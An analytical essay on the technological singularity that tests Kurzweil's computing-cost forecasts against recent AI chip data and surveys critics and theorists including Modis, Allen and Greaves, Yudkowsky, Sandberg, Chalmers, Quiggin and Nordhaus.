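Like AI Impacts, Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) finds no explanation for the choice of a billion. "A billion times all human intelligence" seems to come from taking Kurzweil's milestone from 2001, computing power equal to the whole human race for $1,000, and scaling it up to an assumed budget of $1 trillion a year, which is a billion times as much money. If he had expected the world to spend $10 trillion a year, the same chips in the same year would have made the figure ten billion. He may have had other reasons, but the number looks more like a by-product of two round sums than a threshold he worked out from what a singularity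 requires.

Kurzweil put the milestone at 2049 in 2001 and in the mid-2040s by 2005. Halving the brain estimate accounts for only about eight months of that change, since under the 2001 formula $1,000 buys 10²⁶ cps in late 2048. The date came before the calculation, since Kurzweil had already given it to More in 2002.

The two price figures in steps 3 and 4 don't fit together well. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about thirty doublings. If the first figure is for 2032 and the second for 2045, computing power per dollar has to double every five months for thirteen years, but Kurzweil's own double exponential has it doubling every nine months at that stage. The figure for the early 2030s is probably the inconsistent one. In the questions and answers, Kurzweil says that $1,000 will buy about a thousand brains by 2030, or 10¹⁹ cps, a hundred times the figure in step 3. Reaching 10²⁶ in 2045 from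 there requires a doubling every eight months, close to the nine his formula gives.

But if $1,000 buys 10¹⁹ cps in 2030, a trillion dollars buys a hundred times the capacity of humanity that year, and it is harder to see why the singularity would not come for another fifteen years. AI Impacts gives the book's range for the early 2030s as 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ cps, which is wide enough to include both versions. The yearly doubling that Kurzweil usually quotes is also too slow for his date, since starting from 10¹⁹ in 2030, it reaches 10²⁶ in 2053.

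### What $1,000 buys now

In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil says the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months, and that it had grown about 11,200-fold since the 2005 book came out. The two figures agree, since 11,200 is about thirteen and a half doublings over some eighteen years. Yearly doubling would have given a factor of about 260,000.

The growth has sped up a little over the long run. According to the same book, computing per dollar has risen about 1.6 trillion times since 1959, which works out at a doubling every twenty months up to 2005 and every sixteen months after that. Under the 2001 formula, it should have doubled every twelve months in the second period. In 2001 Kurzweil stressed that his data did not make a straight line on a logarithmic scale. He now describes the new book's graph, which runs from 1939 to 2023, as "a roughly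 straight line", which means ordinary exponential growth.

Letters from Prometheus measures the trend's progress using the data behind that graph, whose last entry is Google's TPU v5e, an AI chip from 2023. By then, $1,000 should have bought around 10¹⁶ cps, but the machines in Kurzweil's own data fell two orders of magnitude short, at about 10¹⁴. The 2001 formula had predicted that computing would pass that level in 2016.

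At sixteen months per doubling, the computing power that $1,000 buys would double about sixteen times between 2024 and 2045, growing by a factor of roughly 55,000. Starting from 10¹⁴ cps in 2024, it would reach about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ cps in 2045. Kurzweil's calculation requires 10²⁶ cps, so the trend in his book falls short by a factor of about 18 million. If the trend continued unchanged, it would reach 10²⁶ cps around 2077. A trillion dollars spent on computers in 2045 would buy about 55 times the capacity of humanity, rather than the billion times in Kurzweil's calculation.

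Sales data give a similar starting level. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at the equivalent of about 4.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The H100 was the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, rates it at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the quarter's chips total about 9 × 10²¹ operations per second. Epoch AI's data on chip performance per dollar list purchases of about $60 billion for the quarter, which means $1,000 bought about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Kurzweil estimated the capacity of one brain at 10¹⁶ operations per second, which would cost about $67,000 at that price. He had expected it to cost $1,000 by 2020. He also mentioned estimates a hundred times lower, which would bring the cost to about $670.

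AI chips are the right comparison for Kurzweil's projections, even though their 8-bit operations are coarse calculations on numbers that can take only 256 values. The projections in his 2001 essay for 2000 onwards assume the simple calculations of neural networks. He thought these were at least a hundred times cheaper than an ordinary processor's calculations, an advantage worth about six years of progress. Even on AI chips, computing is far behind his schedule.

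The choice greatly affects the measured trend. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) looked at the cheapest hardware for 32-bit arithmetic and found computing per dollar rising tenfold every ten to sixteen years, after 25 years in which it had risen tenfold every four years. Tenfold every ten years is a doubling every three years, less than half as fast as Kurzweil's sixteen-month doubling for much the same period. Part of the difference is probably that his record-holders moved to chips that specialise in lower-precision arithmetic. A chip can usually do four times as many 8-bit operations as 32-bit ones, which alone accounts for two doublings, and designers can't repeat that gain indefinitely because there are only so many bits to remove.

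Since 2023 the AI chips that companies buy have improved faster than the hardware in that 2017 study but more slowly than the trend on Kurzweil's graph. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports Epoch AI's August 2026 estimate of a gain of about 49% a year, or a doubling every 21 months. At that rate, $1,000 would buy roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ cps in 2045. *Letters from Prometheus* gives a lower forecast of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ cps, or 10¹⁹ at best. The upper limit seems about right, since it is roughly what Kurzweil's sixteen-month doubling time would produce. The lower range would require progress to slow to about the pace AI Impacts measured in 2017, which could happen but hasn't so far.

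### What the world builds in a year

Kurzweil underestimated how fast spending on computing would grow. He expected it to reach a trillion dollars a year by 2030, and Epoch AI describes capital spending on AI alone as already approaching that. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection of about $764 billion in 2026 for five American companies, and gives about $102 billion for China's largest technology firms. Chips are only part of these sums. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, chip prices exclude the large cost of servers, clusters and buildings.

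The extra spending has made total capacity grow much faster than price-performance. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the latter rate has held since the end of 2025, the chips added in 2026 will be equivalent to about 33 million H100s, or 6.5 × 10²² operations per second. By Kurzweil's measure, that is 6.5 million human brains. His figure for the early 2030s, ten billion brains, is about 1,500 times larger.

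The estimate is rough because most of Epoch AI's intervals span a factor of two, and because it counts only dedicated AI chips from the largest designers and leaves out the processors in phones and personal computers. More than a billion phones sell each year, and the better ones can do tens of trillions of simple operations a second, so including them might double the total. That would still leave a gap of about 750-fold, down from 1,500-fold.

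At 2.5-fold growth a year, a year's chips would match all human brains after eight years, in 2034, only slightly later than Kurzweil expected. But if price-performance improves by 49% a year, spending would have to rise by about 68% a year to supply the rest of the growth. Annual spending on AI chips would go from about $340 billion in 2026 to about $20 trillion in 2034, roughly a sixth of today's world economy. If spending rises only to $1 trillion a year and stays there, a year's chips would match all human brains in about 2042 at Epoch AI's rate of improvement, or 2038 at Kurzweil's.

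Forecasts of the number of chips can make the growth look more certain than it is. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, report that data centres held about 20 million AI chips in the summer of 2026 and are on pace for 200 million by the end of 2028, with the number doubling about every nine months. But Epoch AI's nine-month figure is the doubling time of computing power, which grows faster than the number of chips because newer chips are more powerful. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips rose by 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the total computing power of those shipments doubled. The number of chips will probably grow more slowly than Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report, even if computing power keeps doubling every nine months.

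AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil wants to know when machines will have more capacity than people, but he counts only the computers made in one year, not all those in use. AI Impacts expects annual production and the total in use to be fairly close if hardware lasts only a few years. Fast growth keeps them close even if hardware lasts forever. If yearly output grows 2.5-fold a year, all the chips ever made add up to 1.67 times the latest year's production, so counting them all would make his dates less than a year earlier.

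The billionfold figure is much further off. To reach 10³⁵ cps in 2045, yearly production would have to grow about 4.4-fold every year from its 2026 level. It grew faster than that in 2023 and has grown more slowly since.

Epoch AI has built an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when AI agents work on long tasks, which depends on memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) says that in the year to mid-2026, the capacity of all AI chips sold to date rose 4.6-fold on this index but only 2.6-fold in 8-bit operations. Calculations per second may therefore understate how quickly useful computing is growing. But Kurzweil's calculation concerns yearly output, which rose 3.3-fold on the new index. Nvidia's switch to its Blackwell chips also produced an unusually large jump. The Blackwell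 GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200, while Epoch AI's model projects only a further 2.2-fold increase from the GB300's successor. The index is also theoretical, and in a test with the language model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half of what the index predicted.

Power, as well as money, is an obstacle to reaching 10³⁵ cps. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* gives the improvement in energy efficiency as about 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, chips would be some 600 times more efficient in 2045 than in 2023, but the computers made in 2045 alone would still need nearly 6 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than 300 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

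Kurzweil was counting on nanotube circuits instead. He writes that a cubic inch of them would be about a hundred million times more powerful than a brain. At that density, the whole computing output of 2045 would fit into a cube about 120 metres on a side. The enormous difference between these pictures shows how much the forecast depends on the sixth method of building computers, which was supposed to take over by about 2019. Manufacturers now stack memory chips, but the processors behind the figures for 2026 are still essentially flat pieces of silicon.

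### The software

None of these numbers measures what the computers can do. In both 2001 and 2005, Kurzweil called hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. He expected brain research to supply the software in time, arguing that data on the brain doubled about once a year and that working models followed closely behind.

AI Impacts objects that this shows software developing fast in some sense, but doesn't compare its speed with that of hardware or measure it in years. Kurzweil predicted working models of the whole brain for the mid-2020s, but that date doesn't follow from the doublings. If the number of modelled regions, about two dozen in 2005, had also doubled every year, researchers would have finished by about 2010. He allowed another fifteen years, presumably because he expected the remaining regions to be harder to model or models to grow more slowly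 than data, but he gives no measurement of either. AI Impacts also notes that the advantages he lists for machines over brains, such as accuracy and the ability to run at peak capacity all the time, are real but don't establish an overall advantage.

The software behind today's AI came mainly from training large neural networks. In 2001 Kurzweil had mentioned training such networks to read as one route to intelligent machines, but he called copying the brain's design the most compelling route. In the 2024 book, he explains why neural networks took so long. Researchers had the basic idea by the 1960s, and Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early one, told him in 1964 that adding more layers should overcome its limits. Networks with many layers needed more computing power and training data than researchers could get until the mid-2010s. Most of the field had given up on the method, but it began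 to work as computing power became cheaper. A dollar bought about 2.8 billion times as much computing power in 2016 as in 1969.

This is good evidence for Kurzweil's view that software advances follow from cheap hardware, and it partly answers AI Impacts. It also makes his timetable a less reliable guide to what machines can do, because the method succeeded without a working model of the whole brain and while $1,000 still bought far less computing than he had predicted.

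## Critics and philosophers separate the definitions, 2005 to 2013

*The Singularity Is Near* drew long and sometimes angry criticism, mostly about whether growth in computing could continue and where the software would come from. Some critics attacked a prediction Kurzweil hadn't made, because they combined one writer's description of the event with another's date. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* noted with some scorn that believers squabbled over how the singularity would happen. Several writers, most of them sympathetic to the idea, took these disagreements seriously and tried to work out which claims could be true together.

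### Modis and the S-curve

The milestone charts in Kurzweil's first chapter used data from Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster who had collected lists of the great turning points in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) objected that Kurzweil presented these lists as fifteen independent sources. One list had reached Modis without dates, so he had added them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third came from a class assignment that a biology professor had put online. The fifteenth, which Kurzweil added, was an average of thirteen of the others.

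Modis objected that the data were weak and overlapping, not that anyone had chosen them to fit a curve. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, comes closer to that charge. He warns that it is easy to cherry-pick such events, consciously or not, and that people who expect a singularity are more likely to try fitting curves that have one.

Modis's main argument was that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long, because growth depends on the room left as well as the size already reached. The equation is dx/dt = rx(K − x), where x is the size and K is the ceiling. Its solution is an S-curve called the logistic, which looks like an exponential early on. When the logistic reaches 10% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 11% higher, but by the halfway point the exponential is twice as high.

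Modis used Kurzweil's "knee", the point where growth starts to look explosive, to estimate how far away the ceiling was. He looked at American oil production, world population and the number of transistors on a chip, and judged that the knee came at 3% to 28% of the ceiling. He concluded that any trend at its knee had less than a hundredfold growth left. Modis (2012), *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, lowered that limit to fourteenfold.

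This is a strange argument, because Modis had just pointed out that an exponential has no real knee. It has also failed. By Kurzweil's figures, a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, and the increase is at least a hundredfold after any reasonable discount for lower-precision arithmetic. In his 2012 chapter, Modis predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would grow by at most another factor of eight. The Intel processor he used as his last data point had about 3 billion, and the H100, a chip about one and a half times as large, has 80 billion. He also expected internet use outside the United States and Europe to level off at 33% of the population within ten years. By 2022, about two thirds of all people worldwide were online. His forecast that world population would not exceed 9 billion has been more accurate, though the United Nations now expects a peak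 of 10.3 billion.

Kurzweil answered that new methods replace exhausted ones and that the final limits lie far beyond 2045. Modis (2011) replied in *There will be no singularity* that slow periods separate one S-curve from the next. In the 2012 chapter he added that a series of small S-curves traces a larger one, which also has a ceiling. Products last longest around the larger curve's midpoint, so he thought their lifetimes could show a technology's position on the curve. Windows XP had lasted longest of Microsoft's operating systems, Vista had lasted 57% as long, and he expected Windows 7 to last 53% as long. He inferred that the technology was between 69% and 80% exhausted and that computing faced a lull until about 2030.

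The lull hasn't come. Computing has kept getting cheaper, though more slowly than Kurzweil's 2001 formula required. But Modis was right about the formula. He argued that Kurzweil got a double exponential by dividing an S-curve for performance by an S-curve for price, and that such a ratio can just as easily grow more slowly than an ordinary exponential. Kurzweil's newest graph is roughly straight, so it no longer supports a double exponential.

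Modis also made a forecast from his milestones. He assumed that they all matter equally, and measured the change each one brings by how soon the next one follows. If change grows by the same factor at every milestone, the gaps shrink by that factor too. His fit put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinitely many by 2022. He called this fit exponential, but change grows exponentially only with the milestone's number. Plotted against time, it follows von Foerster's kind of curve and reaches infinity on a particular date. A logistic fit put the next milestone in 2033 and the following one in 2078. In an update twenty years after the original forecast, Modis reports in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the three milestones due by 2018 appeared, and he takes this as confirmation that there will be no singularity.

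The missing milestones don't count against 2045, because Kurzweil had rejected the same kind of extrapolation when Drum tried it, and he never predicted infinite change. Choosing milestones also takes judgment. An enthusiast could nominate the breakthrough in neural networks around 2012, or the chatbots that followed ten years later. Modis partly concedes this in an afterthought to his chapter, where he recalls being told that he should have included Facebook. Perhaps, he writes, milestones seem to crowd together only because people remember recent events better. If so, the forecast for 2033 has no more basis than the one for 2009.

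### Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who later founded a brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves focused more on software. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) accepted that a singularity might happen one day but thought it was a very long way off. They argued, according to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software. Scientists could understand the brain in detail, engineers could duplicate brains without that understanding, or someone could build an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these to succeed by 2045.

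They doubted the first route because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons. Each advance therefore gives researchers more to explain, whereas in Kurzweil's account each advance makes the next one easier. They argued against the second route with the example of a bird, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* takes up. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight without knowledge of how the parts work together.

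Allen and Greaves defined the singularity as the arrival of machines so far beyond people that nobody can predict what follows, and attributed this view to both Vinge and Kurzweil. They combined Vinge's event with Kurzweil's date of 2045. Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 2029, but they thought it would not arrive even by 2045, sixteen years later.

Replies came within days. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, defended the second route, arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. This doesn't meet the objection about the bird. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book, since he cited only the essay of 2001. (Modis, for his part, admitted that he had got fed up around page 150 and stopped.)

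Kurzweil had two substantive answers. One was the same as his answer about chips, that researchers look for a new method when an old one runs out. This argument is weaker for brain research. In computing, calculations per second kept rising through several changes of method. Nobody has a comparable measure of how well people understand the brain, so nobody can show that understanding kept pace.

His other answer was that the brain's design can't be as complicated as the brain, because the design is in the genome and the genome is small. In his reply to Kelly in 2006, Kurzweil put it at 30 to 100 million bytes after compression, which by his reckoning makes the design about a billion times simpler than the brain. Five years earlier, in his reply to Lanier on Edge, he had put it at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. He explained there that the genome specifies processes that begin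 with random wiring and then organise themselves. Much of the variation that Allen and Greaves worried about could then result from a few rules and a lifetime's experience.

That is a fair reply to the claim that every circuit needs its own explanation, but a short design can still be hard to work out. Nobody can guess a good twenty-character password, for example. The genome also produces a brain only through the chemistry of a growing embryo, so neuroscientists can't tell from its size in bytes how long understanding the brain will take.

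Events have mostly supported Allen's view of the brain. Kurzweil expected working models of every brain region in the mid-2020s, but that period has passed without them, and the Allen Institute's *Why don't we understand the brain* describes scientists as still "in the dark about how it works". Kurzweil's view of AI has held up better, though progress came by a route that neither side had emphasised. Allen and Greaves wrote that a singularity on his timeline would "absolutely require" a massive acceleration in brain science. Engineers instead took the third route and built something from scratch, training large neural networks on text and other data. Those networks now do much of the intellectual work that was expected to depend on advances in neuroscience. The complexity brake may well exist, but AI didn't need the brain research it would slow.

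Kurzweil had partly allowed for this. In 2006 he called reverse-engineering the brain "an existence proof" that the software could be found and said it was not the only source of intelligent algorithms. In a way, today's AI also supports part of the argument from the genome. The code that trains a large language model is short, while the numbers the model learns can fill hundreds of billions of bytes. Cannon was right that people could build such a machine without understanding it, though they did so without scanning anyone's brain.

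### Yudkowsky's three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had been writing about machine superintelligence since the 1990s, was annoyed that people mixed several different ideas into what he called "Singularity paste". In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) separated these ideas into three schools, each with a fairly modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
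|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than people's experience suggests | Change follows smooth curves, so one can date new technologies, including AI, fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything beyond that point without being at least as smart | Vinge |
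| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds | The loop runs away and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

The three core claims are consistent and support one another. If technology accelerates, the tools for improving intelligence arrive sooner. If those tools work, the improved minds can improve the tools further, and a world run by such minds would be very strange.

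The strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the first smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. According to the strong event horizon claim, she can't predict what minds smarter than hers will do. According to the strong intelligence explosion claim, she greatly underestimates the speed of progress, because the engineers will by then be thinking at the speed of transistors.

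He explains runaway improvement by analogy with nuclear fission. The outcome depends on how many further improvements of similar size each improvement triggers on average. If the number is 0.9, a single improvement leads to nine more in total and the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the hundredth round alone contains nearly 14,000 improvements. The threshold is exactly 1, whether or not progress before that point was smooth.

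The event horizon's strong claim probably goes too far. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue will move, one has to play as well as it does, but someone who can't predict a single move can still predict that it will win. Similarly, one might be able to predict some things about a world of superior minds if one knew what those minds were trying to achieve. Kurzweil relies on roughly this possibility when he calls seeing past the singularity difficult but not impossible.

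### Sandberg's catalogue

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings in the literature. He agreed that the three big groups were the ones Yudkowsky had described, and traced the grouping back to a comment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1998. Among the others were these:

- A phase transition, in which society or intelligence reorganises itself at a higher level, as single cells once joined into animals.
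- A complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection brings bigger rewards and more instability until a crisis forces a change.
- An inflection point, where progress stops speeding up and begins to slow down.
- Infinite progress in a finite time, which, as Sandberg notes, hardly anyone thinks plausible.

Defining the singularity as an inflection point oddly makes Modis a proponent of it. His logistic curve for cosmic change peaked in the mid-1990s, so by this definition the singularity happened about thirty years ago. Yudkowsky refused to count the inflection point as a school. He wanted to know what would follow from reaching it, and thought a definition without consequences was not a thesis.

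Sandberg also compared the mathematical models, and found that whether a curve reaches infinity can depend on a very small change in the assumptions. Two of the examples, which he takes from Moravec's work, add a slight boost to ordinary exponential growth:

- If dx/dt = (1 + log x)x, then x = exp(e^t − 1), which is a double exponential and stays finite.
- If dx/dt = (1 + (log x)²)x, then x = exp(tan t), which goes to infinity at t = π/2, or about 1.57.

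Both curves start at 1. At t = 1, the first has reached 5.6 and the second, which is heading to infinity, only 4.7. At t = 1.5, the first is at 33 and the second at 1.3 million. Kurzweil had argued for the first kind of curve, reasoning that a network of n people is worth about n log n because each user gains only a little from each additional member. It would be very hard to tell from past data whether he was right.

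Economists who model the growth of knowledge often avoid equations that reach infinity, because infinity is impossible. Sandberg thought this was a poor reason, since physicists still use equations of gravity that contain infinities. A growth model could be accurate for a long time and fail only near the point where it predicts infinity, roughly as the doomsday formula for population did.

Attempts to derive a date for the singularity from historical data gave widely different results. One equation for great shifts in human thought converges on 2053, but Sandberg notes that it is based on only five data points. A study of economic crises gave about 2080, while a study of discoveries in physics found that progress there had peaked around 1925. Sandberg writes that data on past trends might support the accelerating change school, but probably can't support or refute the other two, intelligence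 explosion and event horizon, because both depend on a kind of mind that hasn't existed before.

He found few models of how an intelligence explosion would work. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had proposed a simple one in 1985, which starts when machines reach human level and can join the community of computer scientists. The amount of computing a dollar buys then improves at a rate proportional to the size of that community, people and machines together, while a steady budget buys more machines. If computing per dollar had been doubling every four years, it becomes infinite in under five years in the model. With a tenth of the budget this takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth about 21, so even a much smaller budget delays the explosion only moderately. But this result depends on the assumption that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, however much they have already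 discovered. In a later monograph, Yudkowsky himself called the growth of reinvested intelligence "an open problem". Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* has since classified explosions by what AI improves: software alone, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production.

### Chalmers's numbered argument

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, wanted to know exactly what one has to believe to accept Good's conclusion. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, uses "singularity" only for the intelligence explosion, and distinguishes three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

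1. People will create AI before long, unless something prevents it.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, with the same exception.
3. AI+ will in turn lead to AI++ soon after, again unless something prevents it.
4. Superintelligence will therefore arrive before too long, if nothing gets in the way.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that engineers could in principle emulate, and that unintelligent evolution produced human intelligence, so people should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on the method they use. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) report that Chalmers requires an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Training neural networks seems to qualify, since developers have improved their systems for years by adding data and computing power. Copying a brain might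 not, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original.

The argument depends most on its third premise, Good's loop, which works only if the steps don't shrink too fast. The writer Ramez Naam gives a case where they do in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, and that successor could manage only another 19%. All the steps after the first AI would together no more than double its intelligence, so there would be AI+ but never AI++. Naam's square is only an illustration, and nobody knows what the real relation is.

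Chalmers's argument makes exceptions for "defeaters", by which he means anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Prinz (2013), replying to him, mentions natural disasters and lack of motivation. *Ethics and Superintelligence*, a book draft that builds on Chalmers's argument, offers little hope for deliberate prevention, given that people failed to stop the development of ever more powerful nuclear weapons. Because the argument sets defeaters aside, it concerns what intelligent beings will be able to do, not whether they will do it. A successful worldwide ban would therefore not refute any of its three premises. *The singularity overview and framework* (2012) similarly treats the intelligence explosion and its inevitability as separate theses, with a third about whether the result would be unfriendly.

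Chalmers's time limits are loose. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Prinz infers that superintelligence will not come in the lifetime of anyone now alive, unless people learn to live much longer. That looks like a misreading, because "within centuries" sets only a latest date. Chalmers's conclusion is compatible with 2030, 2045 or 2250. His argument doesn't rely on Moore's law or any other trend, so someone who rejects all of Kurzweil's curves could still accept it.

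The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard an earlier version of Chalmers's paper as a talk and objected, writing for the emerging-technology think tank IEET, that Chalmers wouldn't define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper defines them, but only by comparison with people and mice, so its argument still requires that one being can have much more intelligence than another. Muehlhauser and Salamon tried to avoid the comparison with humans by defining intelligence as how efficiently an agent uses given resources to achieve what it prefers across many areas. This definition makes it possible in principle to compare agents, but they don't say how to measure that efficiency.

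Chalmers's paper drew 26 responses, which he answered in *The Singularity: A Reply*. The large collection *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) defines the singularity as an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation. The definition had to be that broad because the contributors had little else in common. In their chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon defend the idea of an intelligence explosion without assuming that hardware will keep improving exponentially. Modis contributed his case that the singularity can't happen. David Pearce expects the explosion to come from biology, with people as "recursively self-improving organic robots" who edit their own genetic code.

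### Where 2045 belongs

Kurzweil's method comes from the first school. He fitted a smooth curve to the price of computing, extended it, and read off a year. But his language often comes from the other two schools. He described the singularity as something unenhanced people can't follow, which is Vinge's idea, and in his reply to Kelly he called it an event horizon. He also wrote there that the process of creating intelligence would "go into hyper drive" once people could apply the brain's methods to computers, which is close to Good's idea.

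Combining the definitions causes no trouble before human-level AI arrives. A smooth curve can be used to estimate when a horizon will arrive, as Vinge did when he gave a range of 2005 to 2030 and Kurzweil did when he forecast human-level AI for 2029. But Kurzweil also expected machines much smarter than people to be designing the chips in the sixteen years between 2029 and 2045, and his formula doesn't include their effect. Its doubling time shrinks gradually, with no change of pace around 2029. The billionfold level should come well before 2045 if the strong version of the intelligence explosion is right, and nobody in 2005 could have dated it if the strong version of the event horizon is right.

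Kurzweil could answer that his curve already includes the feedback. Computers have helped design computers for decades, so the trend would continue when machines take over the rest of the work. That answer is consistent and may be true, but accepting it means giving up the explosion as Yudkowsky understood it, and "hyper drive" would then mean more of the same growth.

Neither Yudkowsky's three schools nor Sandberg's nine meanings include the merger of people with machines as a definition in its own right. Yudkowsky mentions brain-computer interfaces, but only as one way to get a smarter mind, and his feedback loop works the same whether that mind belongs to an enhanced person or a computer. Any of the three schools could be right even if nobody had merged with a machine.

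## Narrower singularities in economics and law, 2008 to 2021

While philosophers were separating the definitions of "singularity", the word was also becoming a brand. In 2008 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, with a campus at a NASA research park in Silicon Valley. It awarded no degrees and sold short courses on fast-moving technologies to executives and entrepreneurs. Students did not need to expect a singularity. In February 2011 *Time* put Kurzweil's forecast on its cover under the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". The headline brought the date to a much larger audience than the book had, although his definitions of the singularity do not include immortality. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to work on the intelligence explosion. At the end of 2012 the institute sold its name and its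 annual conference to Singularity University and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

*Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* criticizes Kurzweil for defining the singularity more vaguely than earlier writers, who had used the word to mean the arrival of superintelligence. This vagueness probably made the word easier to borrow. Some economists and lawyers defined it in terms of their own fields, and at least the economists' definitions are easier to test than Kurzweil's.

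### Cheap computing and the demand for it

Kurzweil had written that the rate of progress in general doubles every decade, but he gave no unit for progress. In *Kurzweilomics*, the economist Arnold Kling (2005) measured it by output per worker. He took American productivity growth of 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005 and doubled it to 7% for the next decade and 14% for the one after. At those rates, output per worker in 2025 would have been more than seven times its 2005 level, but it actually rose by less than half. The 2045 date didn't depend on this rate, but by Kurzweil's own figures computing became thousands of times cheaper over those years, with little visible effect on the economy as a whole.

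In *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin had observed that people who work with computers feel they are living through unprecedented change, but that progress in most other things has become very slow. His example was Kurzweil's book, which took six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship.

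Quiggin accepted that computers might become a thousand times more powerful in twenty years, and asked what people would do with them. If people did mostly the same things as before, computing would become practically free and the rest of the economy would carry on as usual. Alternatively, digital methods might take over one activity after another, as they had already done with photography and music, and each would then improve as fast as computing. This had happened in communications, where productivity had grown by 4% or 5% a year for decades until around 1990, when progress jumped to 70% a year for anything that people could send digitally.

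Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. A sector adds to economic growth roughly in proportion to its share of all spending, so computing's contribution depends on whether spending on it rises or falls as it gets cheaper. If the price halves ten times, spending on computing grows 32-fold with an elasticity of 1.5 and shrinks to a thirty-second with an elasticity of 0.5. Only an elasticity very close to 1, a condition economists call a knife-edge, keeps the share steady and lets growth continue at its familiar 3% or so.

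Quiggin suggested a reason for this seemingly unlikely coincidence. Each equal improvement in a weather forecast requires multiplying the computing power by the same factor. If each improvement is also worth the same amount, then q units of computing are worth a log q, where a is a constant, and one more unit is worth a/q. A buyer keeps buying until that equals the price p, so pq = a, and total spending stays the same however cheap computing becomes. If most problems are like weather forecasting, the elasticity is 1 and there is no economic singularity, even if Kurzweil's curve for computing is right. In 2005 Quiggin thought the actual elasticity was a little above 1. He was unconvinced that the singularity was near but, unlike most of Kurzweil's critics, would not rule out extremely fast growth.

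### Nordhaus's economic singularity

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won the Nobel prize for his work on climate change, addressed such questions with tests on American data. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) had circulated in drafts since at least 2015. In it, a singularity occurs when an economy's growth rate rises without limit because information capital (computers, software and similar assets) replaces human labour.

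In the draft he first looked at consumers, which is close to Quiggin's question. The goods whose prices had fallen fastest had also lost a little of their share of spending, so demand was slightly too weak to speed up growth. The effect was only about a tenth of a percentage point a year. Even strong demand would not produce a singularity in this way, because the whole economy could grow only as fast as its fastest sector.

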